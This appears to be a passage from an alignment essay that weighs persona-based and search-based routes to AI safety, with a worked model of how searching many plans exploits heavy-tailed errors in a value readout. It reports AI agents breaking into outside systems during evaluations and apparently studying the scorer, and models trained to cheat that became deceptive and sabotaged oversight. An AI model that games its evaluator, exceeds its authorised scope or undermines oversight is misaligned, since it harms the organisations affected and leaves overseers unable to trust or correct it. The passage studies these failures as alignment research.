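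Later events count against the stronger version of his claim. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI's case and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

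Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, so its models may have been wrong about what was in scope. The OpenAI case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the developers' wishes. A test score is a measure of what developers want, much as newspaper reports are a measure of how the town is doing, and the agents apparently put a great deal of work into the measure. This is far from a plan to seize power, and Garriga-Alonso could reasonably say that developers can find and train away this kind of fault. But it shows that capable models don't always do what their developers intend, even when they probably could have worked out what that was.

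Most of Garriga-Alonso's examples involve actions that people can judge once they see them, such as an illegal trade or a lie, so these examples also can't distinguish a model that does what people intend from one that does what people will approve of.

### Searching for high scores

Even if training attaches behaviour to roughly the right concept, the model's estimate of that concept will contain errors, and a search may favour them. Let V be how good a plan really is for people, and let the AI see only a readout

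M = V + E,

where E is the error. Suppose V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and E is independent of it, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The readout is then fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.89 between M and V.

If the AI could see V directly, the best of a million plans would have an average V of about 4.86. If it chooses by M instead, the plan it picks has an average readout of 4.86 × √1.25, or about 5.44. For normal distributions, the expected V at a given readout is M/1.25, so the chosen plan has an average V of about 4.35. The readout overstates the plan's value by more than a point, but the plan is still excellent, and a larger search would find a better one.

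This depends on the error having a normal distribution, in which very large values almost never occur. They are still rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much more common than in a normal one. In the last column below, the error still has a variance of 0.25, but its distribution has the shape of a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution.

| Plans searched | Average V, choosing by V | Choosing by M, normal error | Choosing by M, heavy-tailed error |
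|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 5.44 | 0.01 |

With heavy-tailed error, the highest readout among a million plans is typically above 30. No plan is that good, so nearly all of that readout is error, and the chosen plan is hardly better than one picked at random. Searching more plans makes this worse. On ordinary plans, the two readouts would look about equally reliable.

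Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model trained on a learned reward can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than it was before training, if the reward's error has heavy tails. This can happen even if the training penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If the tails are light, easing that penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future ones might not.

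A result that Garriga-Alonso cites also suggests that readouts can keep working under some optimisation. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained probes to detect lies, then used them in a reward for reinforcement learning. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the probes remained effective throughout without being updated. But lying is a simpler concept than welfare, and the researchers could check whether a statement was a lie.

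Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is misleading to picture an agent as hunting for high scores. A parent who wants a child at university to be happy could pay the child's friends to send cheerful reports, and would later be very confident that the child was happy. But the parent judges this plan by what it does for the child, sees that it does nothing, and drops it. On Turner's view, the trouble comes from building an agent that wants its evaluator to return a high number, because such an agent gains from finding the evaluator's mistakes. An agent that wants the child to be happy can have an imperfect idea of happiness and still do well, since it isn't looking for cases where that idea fails.

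Turner is right that deliberately looking for errors is worse than running into them by accident. The AI in the table runs into them by accident, because it searches many plans and takes the one with the highest readout. To avoid this, Turner's agent has to consider fewer plans or distrust implausibly high readouts.

Distrusting very high readouts can work well. In the heavy-tailed example, the expected V rises with the readout M until M is about 3.2, where the expected V is about 2.3. Above that, it falls, because a very high readout is more likely to be a mistake. An AI that knew this could pick a plan with a readout near 3.2 instead of the one at 30, raising the average V from 0.12 to 2.3. To do so, it would need to know how its own errors are distributed, including errors on kinds of plan it has never seen anyone check.

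This affects the choice between the two routes. Retarget the Search aims all of the AI's planning at a single internal concept, so any flaw in that concept is exposed to the AI's full search ability. A persona modelled on decent people would probably choose as they do, by considering a few sensible plans and rejecting strange ones. Reinforcement learning on results could erode this habit, since it rewards whichever way of choosing plans scores best.

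### Growing beyond human examples

The persona route has its own weakness, because none of the decent people in the training text was a superintelligence. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, March 2026) accepts that the persona account is roughly true but argues that the route still fails.

Bostock argues that to become superintelligent, a model would have to learn concepts that no human author has had. The Assistant's values would then have to extend to things the training text never mentions. This is the ontology problem with many new concepts at once. If people became superintelligent in a way they endorsed, they would extend their values through human kinds of learning and reflection. A model would become superintelligent through a different process, such as solving huge numbers of programming and maths problems for reward. Bostock sees no reason why the two processes should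 lead to the same values, and thinks even a modest difference would be disastrous.

Bostock admits that he doesn't know exactly how human values form, but his argument needs only that the processes differ. He compares them to two people shooting at the same wall in the dark, one with a paintball and the other with an arrow, where the arrow probably won't hit the paint. The comparison assumes that nothing guides both shots to the same place, but something might if the things people value are natural concepts that any capable learner would converge on. Bostock doubts that this is true of his own values, which he thinks are too complex to be found by a learner that favours simple answers.

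One commenter replied that a model will never have to guess what a superintelligence would do, because developers alternate between training for ability and training for character. The motives they reinforce throughout should mostly persist as the model improves. The commenter worried more that a persona that had only ever displayed virtue might behave very differently once the model could tell that it had power, but in that case it would have been misaligned from the start.

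The experiments so far give this reply some support. The effect of reading about good conduct lasted through a round of ordinary fine-tuning. But a few dozen training steps switched off emergent misalignment, so motives probably persist only as long as later training doesn't work against them. Training for ability sometimes does work against them. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main test for misalignment.

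Even if the Assistant's concern for people's welfare lasts through every stage of training, that also answers only part of Bostock's argument. The Assistant would still have to decide what counts as welfare for people who can copy or redesign their own minds. Its existing concern doesn't settle that question, and the model may go about answering it differently than we would.

Another commenter pointed out that people who made themselves more intelligent would have no superintelligent role models either, so the objection may apply to human enhancement as much as to AI. That weakens Bostock's comparison, since he doesn't say how people would grow, but it doesn't make the AI's route any safer.

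The most practical reply in the comments is that developers could aim for AI researchers of roughly human ability instead of superintelligence, and leave the harder problem to them. The training text does describe characters of that ability, and the concept of a decent person would have to guide only fairly familiar work. However, part of that work would be to say how people's values extend to things nobody has considered, and people would have to judge whether the answers were right.
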